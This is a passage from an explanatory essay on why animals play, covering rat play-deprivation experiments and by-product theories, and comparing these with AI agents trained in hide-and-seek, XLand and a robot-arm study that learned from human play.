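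The prediction that play improves recovery from mishaps is the most distinctive of the four, since practising a pounce or building muscle would not obviously teach an animal to save itself from a fall. It is also the one that the main experiments have not tested. Researchers have prevented young rats from wrestling and later tested them in mazes, at levers and in encounters with other rats, but none of these tests makes a rat lose its footing. St John Wallis and colleagues note that most of the evidence on play and flexibility concerns social play, and they call for experiments on running and on play with objects. Researchers could raise littermates with and without room to run, then film them on a floor that tilts without warning.

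Researchers have done much more to test emotional coping, mostly by raising rats without play.

### Raising rats without play

Laboratory rats play most between about three and six weeks of age. In a *play-deprivation* experiment, researchers prevent play during those weeks, then give the rats companions again and test them as adults. The simplest method is to keep each young rat alone. But isolation is stressful and also deprives the rat of touch, grooming and company, so any later problem could have a cause other than the lack of play.

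Several groups therefore put a transparent wall with small holes down the middle of a cage. The rats on either side can see, hear and smell each other, but they can't wrestle.

The literature does not always distinguish isolation from the barrier method. Achterberg, Biemans and Vanderschuren (2024), in *Neurexin1α knockout in rats causes aberrant social behaviour*, call their play-deprived rats "socially isolated", although these rats lived behind a perforated wall. In their review, St John Wallis and colleagues write that play deprivation limits all social contact, and they describe the rats in the best-known experiment on flexibility as isolated. But Achterberg, Lozeman-van 't Klooster and colleagues (2024), in *Effect of social play deprivation on stress sensitivity*, cite that experiment as a source for the barrier method. If the experiment did use a barrier, it is better evidence about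 play than the review suggests.

### When the rewards change places

That experiment is by Bijlsma, Omrani and colleagues (2022), in *Social play behavior is critical for the development of prefrontal inhibitory synapses*. They deprived young male rats of play for three weeks, housed them with companions until adulthood and then tested their *reversal learning*. In this test, an animal learns which of two options gives a reward more often, and then the options swap. They used a probabilistic version, in which each option gave a reward only some of the time.

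The deprived rats earned about as many rewards as the controls but got through more swaps, although one might expect inflexible rats to get through fewer. Bijlsma and colleagues attribute the result to a simpler strategy. St John Wallis and colleagues describe it as repeating a choice instead of responding to feedback, and take it as a sign of poorer flexibility.

A less responsive rat could get through more swaps. Suppose the better lever gives a reward on 80% of presses and the worse one on 20%, and the levers swap once a rat has pressed the better one eight times in a row. A rat that changes lever after every failure completes a run of eight only if its first seven presses are all rewarded, which happens about 21% of the time (0.8⁷). A rat that changes only after two failures in a row completes the run about 81% of the time. After a swap, the second rat makes an average of about 2.8 presses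 on the wrong lever, compared with 1.25 for the first, but it saves much more time than this by staying on the better lever after a single failure.

The experiment therefore shows that rats raised without play made decisions differently, but whether those decisions were worse depends on the task. Ignoring a single failure makes sense if failures are often due to chance, but not if each one means that something has changed. St John Wallis and colleagues also cite an older experiment by Jones, Marsden and Robbins (1991), in which isolated rats responded more rigidly when rewards reversed. This is more direct evidence of rigidity, but the cause may be isolation rather than the lack of play.

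Bijlsma and colleagues also examined the medial prefrontal cortex, an area at the front of the brain that helps an animal hold back a habitual response. They measured the currents by which nerve cells excite or inhibit one another in slices of this tissue from the adult rats. The inhibitory currents were weaker in the deprived rats, but the excitatory currents were normal.

Bijlsma and colleagues also gave some of the deprived rats one hour of play a day. This brought their choices part of the way back to those of normal rats, but their inhibitory currents stayed low. Weaker inhibition therefore can't be the whole explanation for why the deprived rats stuck to old choices. St John Wallis and colleagues suggest that an hour may have been too little for the brain to develop normally, or that the change in the brain came from a lack of company in general.

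Bijlsma, Vanderschuren and Wierenga (2023) report in *Social play behavior shapes the development of prefrontal inhibition* that inhibition fell in the medial prefrontal cortex while the rats were still deprived of play. In the orbitofrontal cortex, another part of the prefrontal cortex, it fell only after the rats could play again, so measurements taken only at the end of the deprivation would have missed this second change.

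### Males, females and half a cage

Marquardt, VanRyzin and colleagues (2023), in *Social play experience in juvenile rats is indispensable for appropriate socio-sexual behavior*, directly compared young rats living alone with young rats living in pairs divided by a perforated wall. Others lived in ordinary pairs. The study used 196 rats in total, and these arrangements lasted two weeks in one version of the experiment and three and a half in another. Every rat then went back to living with its sibling, and most of the tests took place weeks or months later.

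Males that had missed play were worse at mating. After the two-week version, both the barrier males and the isolated males mounted females at a lower rate than the controls. After the longer version, about 40% of the males in each of these groups failed to ejaculate in two tests, against 12.5% of the controls. Because the barrier males had had company throughout, Marquardt and colleagues conclude that the lack of play caused the problem. These percentages are uncertain because the groups had only eight to fourteen animals, so the 12.5% must be one rat out of eight. The researchers also compared each group with the 10% expected from earlier work, not with the controls.

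Other results fit this conclusion less well. After the two-week version, barrier males spent an unusual amount of time near an unfamiliar rat. Isolated males, which had also missed play, did not, and neither did barrier males in the longer version. Marquardt and colleagues suggest that missing play raises sociability at some ages and lowers it at others, so the effects cancelled out over the longer period. This explanation is possible, but they proposed it after seeing the results.

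In the longer version, barrier rats of both sexes also covered more ground in a maze than the controls or the isolated rats. Each barrier rat had only half a cage, while each isolated rat had a whole one, so cramped housing explains the difference better than a lack of play does.

Females showed few lasting effects. Neither sex differed from the controls in anxiety, memory for objects or recognition of a rat it had met before. But Marquardt and colleagues did not test reversal learning, and Bijlsma, Birza and colleagues (2024) found in *Opportunities for risk-taking during play alters cognitive performance and prefrontal inhibitory signalling* that play deprivation affected flexibility in both sexes, so it is too early to conclude that play matters only for males.

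Marquardt and colleagues use their results on aggression to argue against the practice hypothesis. They reason that if play fighting is practice for real fighting, males that missed it should be less aggressive as adults, but theirs were more aggressive. However, the increase was statistically significant only in the isolated males. In the barrier males it fell just short of the usual threshold (p = 0.056), so isolation may account for some of the increase. The opponents were also more than 150 grams lighter than the males they faced, so the test measured how readily a male attacked, not how well he fought, and a male could attack often and still fight badly.

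### Coping with a shock

The theory of training for the unexpected predicts that rats raised without play will cope worse with stressful surprises. Achterberg, Lozeman-van 't Klooster and colleagues tested this in male rats that had spent three weeks behind a barrier. As adults, the rats either spent three hours alone in an unfamiliar cage and then ten minutes in a strange male's cage, or met two strangers at once. The researchers took blood samples to track corticosterone, the main stress hormone in rats.

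The hormone rose and fell similarly whether or not the rats had played. Shortly after the rats met two strangers, it averaged 222 nanograms per millilitre in the play-deprived rats and 156 in the controls, but individual rats varied too much for the difference to be reliable. The deprived rats also behaved normally towards the strange male. The researchers had expected the deprived rats to differ from the controls, particularly in the social tests.

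These challenges were mild, though. Achterberg and colleagues had housed the unfamiliar males without females to make them less aggressive. Some fought anyway, and the researchers excluded from the main analysis the seven rats involved, which had faced the harshest challenge.

Harsher tests have given results closer to the prediction. A review by St John Wallis and colleagues describes a study by Von Frijtag and colleagues (2002) in which rats kept alone during the play period later suffered more injuries from an aggressor and made more distress calls. Hamsters deprived of play are more prone to *conditioned defeat*, in which an animal that has lost a fight keeps behaving submissively. An hour of play a day prevented this in an experiment by Whitten and colleagues (2025), also described in the review.

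These results give the prediction its clearest support, but they come from the experiments that do the least to separate play from company. The rats had lived alone, so they lacked company as well as play, and the hamsters' hour of play also gave them company and touch. The review also cites a contrary result, that mice that were more playful when young were more anxious and explored less later. Nobody had controlled how much those mice played, so an anxious temperament might have caused both the early play and the later behavior.

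### Learning to take turns

Sergio and Vivien Pellis, who have spent decades studying how rats wrestle, explain the benefits of play more narrowly. They argue that play fighting trains reciprocity. Two young rats compete to reach each other's necks, but each has to let the other succeed some of the time. According to *Play partner preferences among groups of unfamiliar juvenile male rats*, this cooperation keeps the encounter playful. To cooperate this way, a rat has to track its own actions, read its partner's reactions and adjust before the game turns into a fight.

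*The rough-and-tumble play of rats as a natural behavior* reports that rats don't need the cortex to play the normal amount or use the full set of playful movements, but they do need the prefrontal cortex to adjust their play to who their partner is and what it is doing. If wrestling exercises this ability, we would expect changes in the prefrontal cortex when young rats can't wrestle.

The Pellis account and training for the unexpected give different explanations for why a rat rolls onto its back. For Špinka and colleagues, the rat is exposing itself to a loss of control. On the Pellis account, it is giving its partner a turn and learning how much to concede. The two accounts also differ over what should happen when play becomes rougher or more one-sided. A rat that keeps losing to a stronger partner gets plenty of practice at being out of control but little at taking turns.

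Ham, Szabo and colleagues (2024), in *Quality not quantity*, raised young rats of a less playful strain, F344, with partners from a more playful one. The mismatch in playing style led to poorer outcomes for the F344 rats, which fits reciprocity better than the idea that more upsets are better. *Groups of familiar male rats form unstable partner preferences when play fighting* similarly concludes from several experiments that both too little play and too much can make fights lopsided and harm development. Young rats may guard against this by spreading their attacks among partners, since they wrestle even with those they like least.

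Špinka and colleagues could reply that a rat that always loses never regains control, and so misses half of the training. That reply is fair, but it brings their theory close to the Pellis account, at least for wrestling. The theories would still differ over an animal that leaps and tumbles alone. According to Špinka and colleagues, it should learn something, even though it can't learn reciprocity without a partner.

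Bijlsma, Birza and colleagues came nearest to separating the effects of physical risk and social play, by varying both how much risk rats could take while playing and whether they could play socially. Risky play increased inhibitory currents in the medial prefrontal cortex of males but not of females. Depriving rats of social play reduced these currents in both sexes, and the researchers conclude that a chance to take risks can't replace play with a partner. So physical risk does seem to have an effect, as Špinka and colleagues would expect, but at least some of what rats get from wrestling depends on the partner.

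### What else the barrier removes

A young rat behind a barrier still has company, so a problem that appears in both barrier rats and isolated rats is unlikely to come from loneliness alone. But Marquardt and colleagues acknowledge that the barrier also prevents grooming and halves the space. It stops the rats from huddling together too. A critic could say that the experiments show the importance of touch, and that play is just the most visible way young rats touch.

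Housing a young rat with an adult deals with this objection. In *Plasticity in the prefrontal cortex of adult rats*, Bell and colleagues raised juveniles with either siblings or adults. Adult rats don't play with juveniles, so the young rat has contact and a full cage but no wrestling. St John Wallis and colleagues cite this work as evidence that play helps to prune the branches of nerve cells in the frontal cortex, a normal part of growing up. An adult also differs from a sibling in other ways, and may be more intimidating. Still, isolation, barriers and adult cagemates each have different faults, and the young rats that couldn't wrestle developed differently in all three, so the lack of play is the most likely common cause.

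It is less clear how much difference play makes. Achterberg, Biemans and Vanderschuren tested whether missing play would worsen the effects of a genetic fault. They used rats without neurexin1α, a protein that helps nerve cells to connect and that researchers have linked to autism and schizophrenia. Half of these rats, and half of a normal group, spent the usual three weeks behind a barrier that prevented play. Lacking the protein had obvious effects, including more play and sexual mounting at the wrong age. Missing play changed later social behaviour only subtly and did not alter the effects of lacking the protein.

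Even if play does make animals more flexible, it may do so because it is enjoyable. St John Wallis and colleagues point out that good moods may themselves increase flexibility. Horses in a positive state were quicker to stop responding to a signal that no longer brought a reward, and rats in chronic pain were slower. Perhaps young rats behind a barrier grow up more rigid simply because they miss an hour or two of pleasure a day and are less happy. In that case, the falls and reversals in play would not contribute to flexibility.

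St John Wallis and colleagues favour the idea that play builds flexibility and resilience, but they call the support for it preliminary, whether it comes from experiments that deprive rodents of play, studies of playful personalities in people or play programmes for children. The children's results are mixed. Eight weeks of pretend play, seven weeks of role play and a single nine-minute session of physical play each made children better at sorting cards when the rule changed. Six weeks of acting out roles did not, and neither did five weeks of fantasy play or of ball games. Where the programmes helped, the researchers tested the children at the end and did not check whether the improvement lasted.

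### A skill for when things go wrong

The skill that Špinka and colleagues describe is finding some way to regain control, whatever has happened. It is therefore more general than the skills in the practice hypothesis. It has no movement of its own, which makes it harder to recognise than a pounce or a fighting hold, whose successes an observer can count. An animal shows the skill only when something has gone wrong, so on an ordinary day a rat that has it may behave like one that lacks it.

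This could be why deprivation had such small effects in the neurexin experiment. To test adult social behaviour, the researchers put two unfamiliar rats with the same upbringing into a cage they both knew and watched them for fifteen minutes. Meeting a stranger in a familiar place is a mild surprise at most. The rats' upbringing did make a difference in reversal learning, where something goes wrong because a choice that used to earn a reward stops earning one.

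A small test by Marquardt and colleagues shows the same pattern within a single task. They shut one rat of a pair in a box, let cold water drip on it and timed how long its cagemate took to open the door. They repeated this daily for twelve days. Rats that lived behind a barrier were slower than controls for the first six days and about as fast for the last six, by which time the emergency had become routine. Marquardt and colleagues suggest that the barrier rats were at first worse at reading the trapped rat's distress. Each group had only four or five rats. The barrier rats were also still deprived of play during the test, so it provides no evidence about adults.

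The theory is also hard to refute, because the skill it proposes stays hidden when animals are calm. Whenever animals raised without play do well, a supporter can say that the test wasn't upsetting enough. Researchers could prevent this by deciding beforehand what counts as a loss of control and testing the same animals before and after one. If the theory is right, animals raised with and without play should perform about equally well in calm conditions, but those that had played should recover faster after losing control.

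## Play as a by-product with no function

Biologists who look for the benefits of play usually assume that it must have some. Their argument from cost has three steps:

1. Play is costly, because it uses energy and exposes young animals to danger.
2. Natural selection removes costly behaviour that brings no benefit.
3. Animals still play, so play must bring a benefit.

Sharpe argues this way in Natural History. She found that play didn't make meerkats better fighters, and that playful pups were just as aggressive towards their littermates, did no more babysitting and didn't leave home with their favourite playmates. She still concluded that play has a function, and suggested, partly from research on rats, that it promotes growth of the cerebral cortex. If play's drawbacks do mean that it must have a benefit, that is a reasonable response to a negative result, since the benefit must lie somewhere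 else. Otherwise, biologists may be looking for a function that doesn't exist.

### What play costs

Before the 1980s, biologists assumed that play was a burden on animals but had not measured how much energy it used. Sharpe summarises the later measurements in comments under her blog post *So you think you know why animals play* (2011). Play takes about 1% of the daily energy budget in white-tailed deer, 2% in pronghorns, 2% to 3% in rats and 4% to 9% in cats. She points out that nobody can say which of these amounts are trivial. But the pronghorn study found that fawns would have been 7% larger at weaning if they had put the energy into growth.

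Danger can be a much bigger drawback. A researcher in South America saw sea lions catch 26 fur seal pups, and about 22 of the pups were playing at the time, although pups spend only 6% of their time playing. On these figures, a minute of play was more than 80 times as dangerous as a minute of anything else. Some of that risk may come from playing in or near the water, where sea lions can reach pups more easily.

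The best experimental evidence of play's energy demands comes from meerkats. Sharpe, Clutton-Brock and colleagues (2002), in *Experimental provisioning increases play in free-ranging meerkats*, gave wild meerkats extra food for four to eight weeks. These meerkats played more than twice as much as those that got no extra food. The researchers established that the extra energy contributed to this increase, not only the time saved on foraging. The weight a meerkat gained in a day didn't predict how much it played afterwards, but its weight gain over six weeks did.

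The experiment shows that energy limits play, but that alone doesn't show that play is adaptive. Selection depends on how many surviving offspring an animal leaves, and an animal that plays mostly when it is well fed may lose none by using energy it can easily spare. Meerkat pups do have another use for the energy, because pups that outgrow their siblings become better foragers and are more likely to breed. Sharpe and colleagues therefore call the harm to a pup's future breeding "potentially high" and conclude that play must be adaptive. But they inferred that harm from the value of growth, without counting lost offspring.

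Schulz (2025), in *Play*, notes that many other animals are also much less likely to play when they are hungry, stressed, sick or injured. This is weaker evidence than the feeding experiment that play has drawbacks for the animal, because Burghardt's definition requires a playing animal to be fed and healthy. Observers who follow that definition may not count the same movements as play when an animal is hungry. For example, the otters' juggling before meals may have been foraging.

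### Functions and side effects

Even a small reproductive disadvantage adds up if it persists over generations. If playful animals leave 1% fewer offspring than unplayful ones, the ratio of playful to unplayful animals falls by 1% each generation and halves in about 69 generations (0.99⁶⁹ ≈ 0.5). This assumes that animals inherit playfulness. Sharpe notes that they can, since researchers have bred a highly playful strain of house mouse, a species that normally hardly plays.

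But selection can't always remove a useless behaviour without also removing something useful. A *function* of a trait is an effect for which selection favoured the trait. A *side effect* is anything else the trait does. Pumping blood is a function of the heart, while the thumping sound is a side effect, even though doctors find it useful.

Schulz gives a possible example from play. Dolphins blow nets of bubbles to catch fish, and they may also blow them when no fish are around. Suppose that a tendency to blow bubbles gives a dolphin 5% more offspring through better fishing, but 1% fewer through idle bubble-blowing. The tendency will spread because the dolphin still has a net gain of 4%. A dolphin that blew bubbles only at fish would do better still, but such dolphins can take over only if a mutation stops the idle bubble-blowing without making them worse at fishing. The argument from cost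 therefore works only if selection can separate play from the useful traits that give rise to it.

Some of the disagreement is about the word "function". Pellis, Pellis and Himmler (2014), in *How Play Makes for a More Adaptable Brain*, count any contribution to survival and reproduction as a function, so a by-product has one as soon as it happens to help the animal. The stricter definition used here also requires that selection has favoured the by-product for that help.

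### Play from spare resources

The idea that young animals play because they have energy to spare is older than the practice hypothesis. The philosopher Herbert Spencer developed the idea from a suggestion by the poet Friedrich Schiller. Groos argued that it explained less than people thought and reversed it, proposing that animals have a period of youth so that they can play.

Burghardt revived part of the older idea in his *surplus resource theory*, which he developed while working on reptiles. He proposes that play appears when an animal has enough energy, time and safety, along with a varied stock of instinctive movements, whether or not play does the animal any good. Reptiles rarely seem to play. They generally have no parents to feed and protect them, their metabolic rate averages about a tenth of a typical mammal's, and they have fewer kinds of movement to play with. Yet a young Komodo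 dragon at the National Zoo in Washington shook old shoes as a dog shakes a slipper, without trying to eat them, and had tugs-of-war with a keeper.

Comparisons between species fit surplus resource theory. According to Knowable Magazine's *Why animals play*, octopuses seem to play little in the wild, where they are busy hiding and finding food, but play eagerly with toys in a tank. Howler monkeys spend so long digesting leaves and other fibrous food that they rarely play, unlike the fruit-eating spider monkeys that live near them. However, if play is useful, animals should also play when they have the most resources to spare, as they do in Mallpress and Špinka's model. The young Assamese macaques, which kept playing when there was less food, are harder for surplus resource theory to explain.

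Burghardt thinks some play, which he calls primary-process play, comes from boredom, excess energy or immature behaviour and need not have any lasting effect. Other play keeps an animal's body and behaviour in good condition, and some may be essential for normal development. He admits that nobody yet knows which kinds of play have which effects.

In *Modeling play*, Pellis, Burghardt and colleagues (2015) separate how play began from what it does now. Pellis, Pellis and Himmler report that play occurs in only five of about thirty phyla, the major groups of animals. These five are so distantly related that play must have arisen many times. The earliest forms may have had no function, and some lineages could have put play to use later. Play might therefore benefit rats but not turtles.

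Play in rats and their relatives shows how a by-product might become useful. Young rats target the neck in play, as adults do in mating, but the rump and flanks in a serious fight. Pellis and colleagues suggest that play began when fragments of mating behaviour appeared early, in young animals that had plenty of food and protection. Once every young rat had this experience, brain development could come to depend on it. Selection could then favour changes that increased wrestling.

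If this is right, the experiments on rats raised without play show less about how play originated than they seem to. A brain that has come to depend on wrestling will develop badly without it, even if wrestling gave no advantage to the first rats that wrestled.

### A model in which useless play spreads

Play that starts as a by-product still has to spread despite its disadvantages. Auerbach, Kanarek and colleagues (2015), in *To play or not to play*, simulated animals that reproduce once, without mating. Each animal forages when its energy falls below a set level and otherwise rests. Its foraging success depends on its skill and on how much food is left. Food runs down during each generation and returns to its starting level for the next. The researchers then introduced a mutation that makes animals sometimes play when they aren't hungry. In the model, play uses more energy than resting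 and carries a higher risk of death, and the animals learn nothing from it.

When food was plentiful, the mutation spread through the whole population, and animals ended up playing for about 10% of the time when they weren't hungry. Players got hungry sooner, so they foraged sooner and left less food for the others. Auerbach and colleagues describe this as spiteful, because play harms the player but can harm its rivals more. In another version, where play also improved foraging, play spread faster and the animals played more and more until they used up the food too quickly. The population of players then collapsed and play disappeared.

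The model counts against the claim that play must persist because it teaches the animal something. People often add this claim to the argument that selection removes wasteful behaviour, which the model doesn't quite refute. Its players benefit by eating before their rivals, and on the strict definition, making an animal hungry sooner could even count as a function of play. The researchers also fixed the energy level at which animals start to forage. A mutant that foraged sooner without playing might get the same head start using less energy, but the model doesn't include one.

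### Play as a by-product of curiosity

Jean-Baptiste Leca, a primatologist who studies macaques that play with stones, suggests that play comes from curiosity. Knowable Magazine reports his observation that many young animals have an innate need to explore, which can help them find food. In an animal with enough brainpower and spare time, this curiosity can spill over into play. Leca has seen no evidence that playing with stones teaches macaques to use them for anything practical, such as cracking nuts. If he is right about curiosity, natural selection might be unable to eliminate play without making animals worse at exploring.

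Curiosity explains a young animal's play with a new toy better than it explains a rat's wrestling with the same siblings day after day. Play that arises from curiosity could also have a function. *Stone handling, an object play behaviour in macaques* (Nahallage, Leca and Huffman, 2016) suggests that handling stones may help motor development in young monkeys and help maintain the nervous system in older ones.

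### Replies from the other side

Biologists who think play is adaptive can answer that it sometimes does too much harm to be a mere by-product. Pellis and colleagues cite wild chimpanzees in West Africa, whose play fighting appears to spread lethal diseases that may kill many juveniles in some years. They reason that greater harm suggests greater benefits, since play would otherwise have disappeared. The reasoning is the same as when play uses 2% of an animal's energy, but it is more convincing when play carries a high risk of death.

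Pellis and colleagues also point out that selection seems able to remove play. The common ancestor of rats, mice and hamsters probably had moderately complex play fighting. Some of its descendants now have more elaborate forms, while others have simpler ones or hardly play at all. They infer that lineages lose play when its benefits are too small. These losses are good evidence that play isn't an unavoidable by-product of being a young rodent. But the species that stopped playing may have lost the spare food or safety that made play possible, so the losses don't show that play is useful in the species that kept it.

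The details of play are better evidence that it has a function. If play were a by-product of mating or hunting, it should look like fragments of mating or hunting. A by-product account does not easily explain the self-handicapping that Špinka and colleagues describe, or why rats have developed ways of defending themselves that prolong a wrestling match. Both features are easier to explain if selection has shaped play for a purpose.

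Sergio Pellis also points to the harm rats suffer when they grow up without playmates, but he suspects that a small amount of play is enough to prevent it. Any further play may be only fun. This would help explain why the most playful meerkats and otters did no better than the others, since even the least playful may have had enough. It would also mean that much of an animal's play has no function, even in a species that needs some.

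### What carries over to machines

Schulz mentions that play has inspired work on artificial intelligence, in the hope that machines that play will behave more robustly and flexibly. Animals are a weaker precedent for this than they seem, because if a kitten's play trains useful skills, selection has had many generations to shape it. Kittens that enjoyed pouncing on small moving things would have left more descendants than kittens that enjoyed something less useful, so kittens would have come to enjoy the kinds of play that teach skills cats need.

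The hide-and-seek game that OpenAI's agents played has no such history. Training adapted the agents to the game without fitting the game itself to any outside need. Even if play prepares young animals well for adult life, that is little reason to expect a simulated world to prepare a machine for new tasks.

Developers do provide a kind of selection. They try different environments and reward formulas, and keep the ones that raise a model's test scores. Over many rounds, this can tune training to needs outside the game, but only those the tests measure. Unlike evolution, developers can also plan ahead and build a world to teach a certain skill. Neither process favours a skill that is both untested and unforeseen. Such a skill can still appear, most likely as a side effect of learning something that training rewards.

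Side effects can also be harmful. If a form of play regularly taught young animals something that got them killed, selection would tend to remove it. Developers might keep a training method with a comparable fault as long as its test scores were good, unless they noticed the fault some other way.

The analogy still holds for learning within a single lifetime. A kitten can learn from a missed pounce whatever the evolutionary reason for its pouncing, and an agent in a varied world can learn something that proves useful elsewhere. The by-product theory supports this possibility, because if play began without a function, its first useful effects appeared before selection had shaped it. But those effects may have been rare accidents. Selection would have preserved the lucky cases and removed many of the others, so we can't tell from the animals that play today how often play teaches anything useful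 before selection has shaped it.

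## Skills that appear when agents are trained in open-ended games

Researchers can put untrained agents into a new game and record the skills that appear. If the agents compete, each side's new strategies create problems for the other, so the game gets harder without anyone changing the rules. Computer scientists call this series of problems an *automatic curriculum*.

An automatic curriculum lets a simple reward produce skills that nobody specified. The curriculum can stop if one side finds a strategy that the other can't counter, or it can cycle through the same strategies, as it would in rock-paper-scissors.

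### Six stages of hide-and-seek

OpenAI's 2019 hide-and-seek experiment is still one of the clearest examples, though its agents were tiny by current standards. Baker and colleagues put one to three hiders and one to three seekers into a simulated space with walls, two ramps and three to nine boxes. An agent could move, grab an object or lock it in place, and only its own team could unlock it. Each game lasted 240 steps. For the first 96, the seekers couldn't move and nobody scored. On each later step, the hiders got +1 if all of them were out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers got the opposite.

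The agents went through six stages:

1. Seekers chased hiders, and hiders ran away.
2. After about 25 million games, hiders pushed boxes together or against walls and locked them to make a shelter.
3. About 75 million games later, seekers dragged a ramp to the shelter and jumped in.
4. After another 10 million games, hiders moved the ramps to the edge of the play area and locked them there before building.
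5. After about 380 million games in all, seekers took a box to a locked ramp, climbed onto the box and rode it to the shelter.
6. Hiders locked every box before they built their shelter.

Riding works because a quirk in the simulation lets an agent push itself along even when its feet are off the ground, so if it grabs the box beneath it, the box moves too. Baker and colleagues had believed that moving the ramps away would be the last stage. Hiders needed about 10 million games to find that defence, and seekers needed some 270 million more to get round it. Moving a ramp is a single change, while riding a box takes several actions in the right order, most of which bring no advantage on their own.

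In a variant of the game where hiders had to protect food from the seekers, the hiders used the preparation time to push the motionless seekers into a corner and wall them in with boxes. The researchers had expected the hiders to build a large fort around the food.

The curriculum was less automatic than the list suggests, because the designers had to provide a varied world and enough computing power for agents to solve the problems that competition created. When the researchers removed the inner walls and fixed the number of agents, the boxes and the starting positions, only two stages appeared. Training on smaller batches of experience also failed. Baker and colleagues also think this world probably allows no more than six stages, so even their game was not truly open-ended.

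Competition had an advantage over curiosity because competing agents learned from losing that boxes mattered, while curious agents needed the researchers to direct them to the boxes. The curious agents, which were rewarded for reaching unfamiliar situations, moved boxes a lot when the researchers measured novelty only by the boxes' positions, but much less when novelty covered everything the agents could observe.

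### Five tests outside the game

Baker and colleagues tested whether these skills were useful elsewhere by *fine-tuning* the hide-and-seek agents, which means training their networks further on new tasks. They compared these agents with untrained agents and with agents trained to seek novelty. For the counting test, they left the trained network unchanged and added a small component to read out its answer.

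| Test | Task | Result for hide-and-seek agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lock and return | Find a box among six rooms, lock it and go back to the start | Slightly better than both other groups |
| Sequential lock | Discover the order in which four boxes will lock | Slightly better than both other groups |
| Blueprint | Put boxes on marked sites | Slightly better than both other groups |
| Object counting | Watch six boxes go out of sight and report how many went each way | Slightly worse than agents trained on novelty |
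| Shelter | Build a shelter around a cylinder | Same final score as untrained agents, but slower to learn |

The last result is the most striking, because these agents had built shelters in millions of games. Baker and colleagues suspect that the agents could reuse what they had learned about perceiving the world, but that their building skills were too closely tied to hide-and-seek to adapt. The method may also have hidden some of the skill. Before fine-tuning, the researchers reset each network's last layer, which turns its internal activity into actions, so the test measured how fast an agent could relearn to build, not whether it already could.

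The researchers also tested agents saved at each of the six stages. Scores on the lock-and-return test rose from stage to stage, and the final agents did 20% better than those from the first. But on the building tests, agents from the first stage, which had not yet used any tools, did about as well as later ones. Counting scores were highest in the first stage and then fell.

Hide-and-seek improved the agents' memory and navigation, which they had used throughout the game. If it worked as Groos thought play does, building should have improved most instead. The counting result suggests that agents can also lose a useful ability when the game no longer requires it. These differences are small and come from a handful of training runs, so the pattern is only suggestive.

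### A world that keeps producing new games

One way to stop skills from becoming tied to a single game is to train on many games. Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, did this at the AI company DeepMind with a simulated world called XLand. A program generated the landscape, the objects and a goal for each player. It built goals from simple conditions, such as holding a purple sphere or seeing an opponent, and joined them with "and", "or" and "not". At each step, the reward was

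reward = the largest value among the options, where each option has the value of its least satisfied condition

Each condition counts as 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. Suppose the goal is "hold the purple sphere near the yellow one, or see the opponent". An agent that holds the purple sphere away from the yellow one gets min(1, 0) = 0 for the first option. If it can see the opponent, the second option is worth 1, so it still gets the reward.

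Most games generated this way are too easy or too hard to teach an agent anything, so the system tested each game before using it for training. It ran the game ten times with the agent and ten times with a player that acted at random. It kept the game only if the agent seldom scored highly but reliably beat the random player, and the random player did badly. The system also adjusted the thresholds for these tests during training by copying the settings of more successful agents. In a comparison midway through the project, performance fell by about 65% without this selection of games.

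Training ran through five generations, in which new agents learned partly by imitating the best agent of the previous generation. The first two generations used a different reward: the agent scored whenever its goal changed from unmet to met, or back again. An agent that had put a ball on the right floor had to take it off to score again. This resembles the way Špinka and colleagues think animals give up control and regain it, but Stooke and colleagues chose this reward because the ordinary one discouraged agents from touching anything once they had reached a good position.

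After training on about 700,000 games, the final agent earned at least some reward on every test task that a person could solve. None of those tasks had appeared in training.

### What the XLand probe tasks found

Stooke and colleagues also wrote tasks by hand to test particular abilities. In one, the agent had to reach a pyramid on an upper floor that had no ramp, a situation it never met in training. It threw objects around until a slab landed against the edge of the floor, then froze the slab in place with a gadget and walked up it. The researchers describe this as simple tool use, but acknowledge that the agent may have thrown the objects out of a habit of stirring things up when it was stuck. The agent failed when it had to build several ramps, and it fell into the gap when it had to bridge one. It seems to have recognised a ramp when one appeared, without being able to plan one.

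The evidence for trial and error is stronger. The agent had to put a black cube and a yellow cube near a purple one, but not near each other. It rearranged them for about 50 seconds, looking at the result between attempts, and stopped when the arrangement was right. Random shuffling would not explain why it stopped there, and the agent couldn't see its reward, so it must have recognised the solution by looking. Still, this was one example that the researchers chose to show.

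They studied cooperation more systematically by pairing 13 versions of the agent from different points in training and running each pair in 1,000 worlds. In one game, an agent chose between two equally convenient spheres, one of which the other player needed. When playing with copies of themselves, later versions more often took the sphere that avoided a conflict, although this didn't clearly increase their reward. In another game, agents cooperated more with copies of themselves as training went on but tended to dominate weaker, earlier versions, so their cooperation wasn't a general willingness to help.

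Fine-tuning had a much larger effect than in hide-and-seek. Stooke and colleagues gave the agent about 30 minutes of further training on each of a set of handwritten tasks. Its average score rose from 39% to 77% of the maximum the rules allowed, while agents trained from scratch reached about 9% in the same time. The agent at first failed completely at a task that required leading another player onto a certain floor, but it learned to do this reliably.

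These results show that earlier training in XLand helps with new XLand tasks. They are weaker evidence that variety was the reason, because the fine-tuning comparison didn't include an agent trained for just as long on a single game. The new tasks also used familiar controls, objects and types of goal.

### A robot arm that learned from human play

Agents can also learn from human play. In *Learning Latent Plans from Play* (Lynch, Khansari and colleagues, 2019), people used virtual-reality equipment to control a simulated robot arm at a desk with a drawer, a sliding door, a block and three buttons. They had no assigned task and did whatever they were curious about.

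The training method turns this recording into lessons without anyone labelling it. It cuts out a short stretch, treats the final moment as the goal and trains a model to reproduce the operator's actions on the way there. The basic version minimises

loss = −(1/κ) × Σ log π(aₜ | sₜ, s_g)

Here κ is the number of steps in the stretch, aₜ is the operator's action at step t, sₜ is the situation at that step and s_g is the goal. The loss falls as the model gives a higher probability, π, to the operator's actions. The formula has no reward term. The full version also learns a compact description of each way to reach a goal, because a person might place a ball in a cup or toss it in, and a blend of the two movements would probably miss.

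Lynch and colleagues tested the model on 18 tasks, such as opening the drawer. It succeeded 85.5% of the time, compared with an average of 70.3% for 18 separate models, each trained on 100 demonstrations of a single task. All the models in this comparison received the exact positions of objects instead of camera images. But the model trained on play had up to three hours of recordings, while the demonstrations lasted an hour and a half in total. With only 30 minutes of play, a third as much data as the demonstrations, it scored 71.8%, about the same as the single-task models. Play was efficient because it was varied, covering about four times as many arrangements of the objects as the demonstrations did in the same amount of time.

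The model also tried again when it failed, which models trained on demonstrations didn't do. In one run it made three attempts to close the sliding door. Lynch and colleagues suggest that it learned this from the play recordings, because a person who is playing may drop a block and pick it up again. Researchers would throw out a demonstration with a mistake like that. The model also coped better when the researchers moved the arm up to 40 centimetres from its usual starting position.

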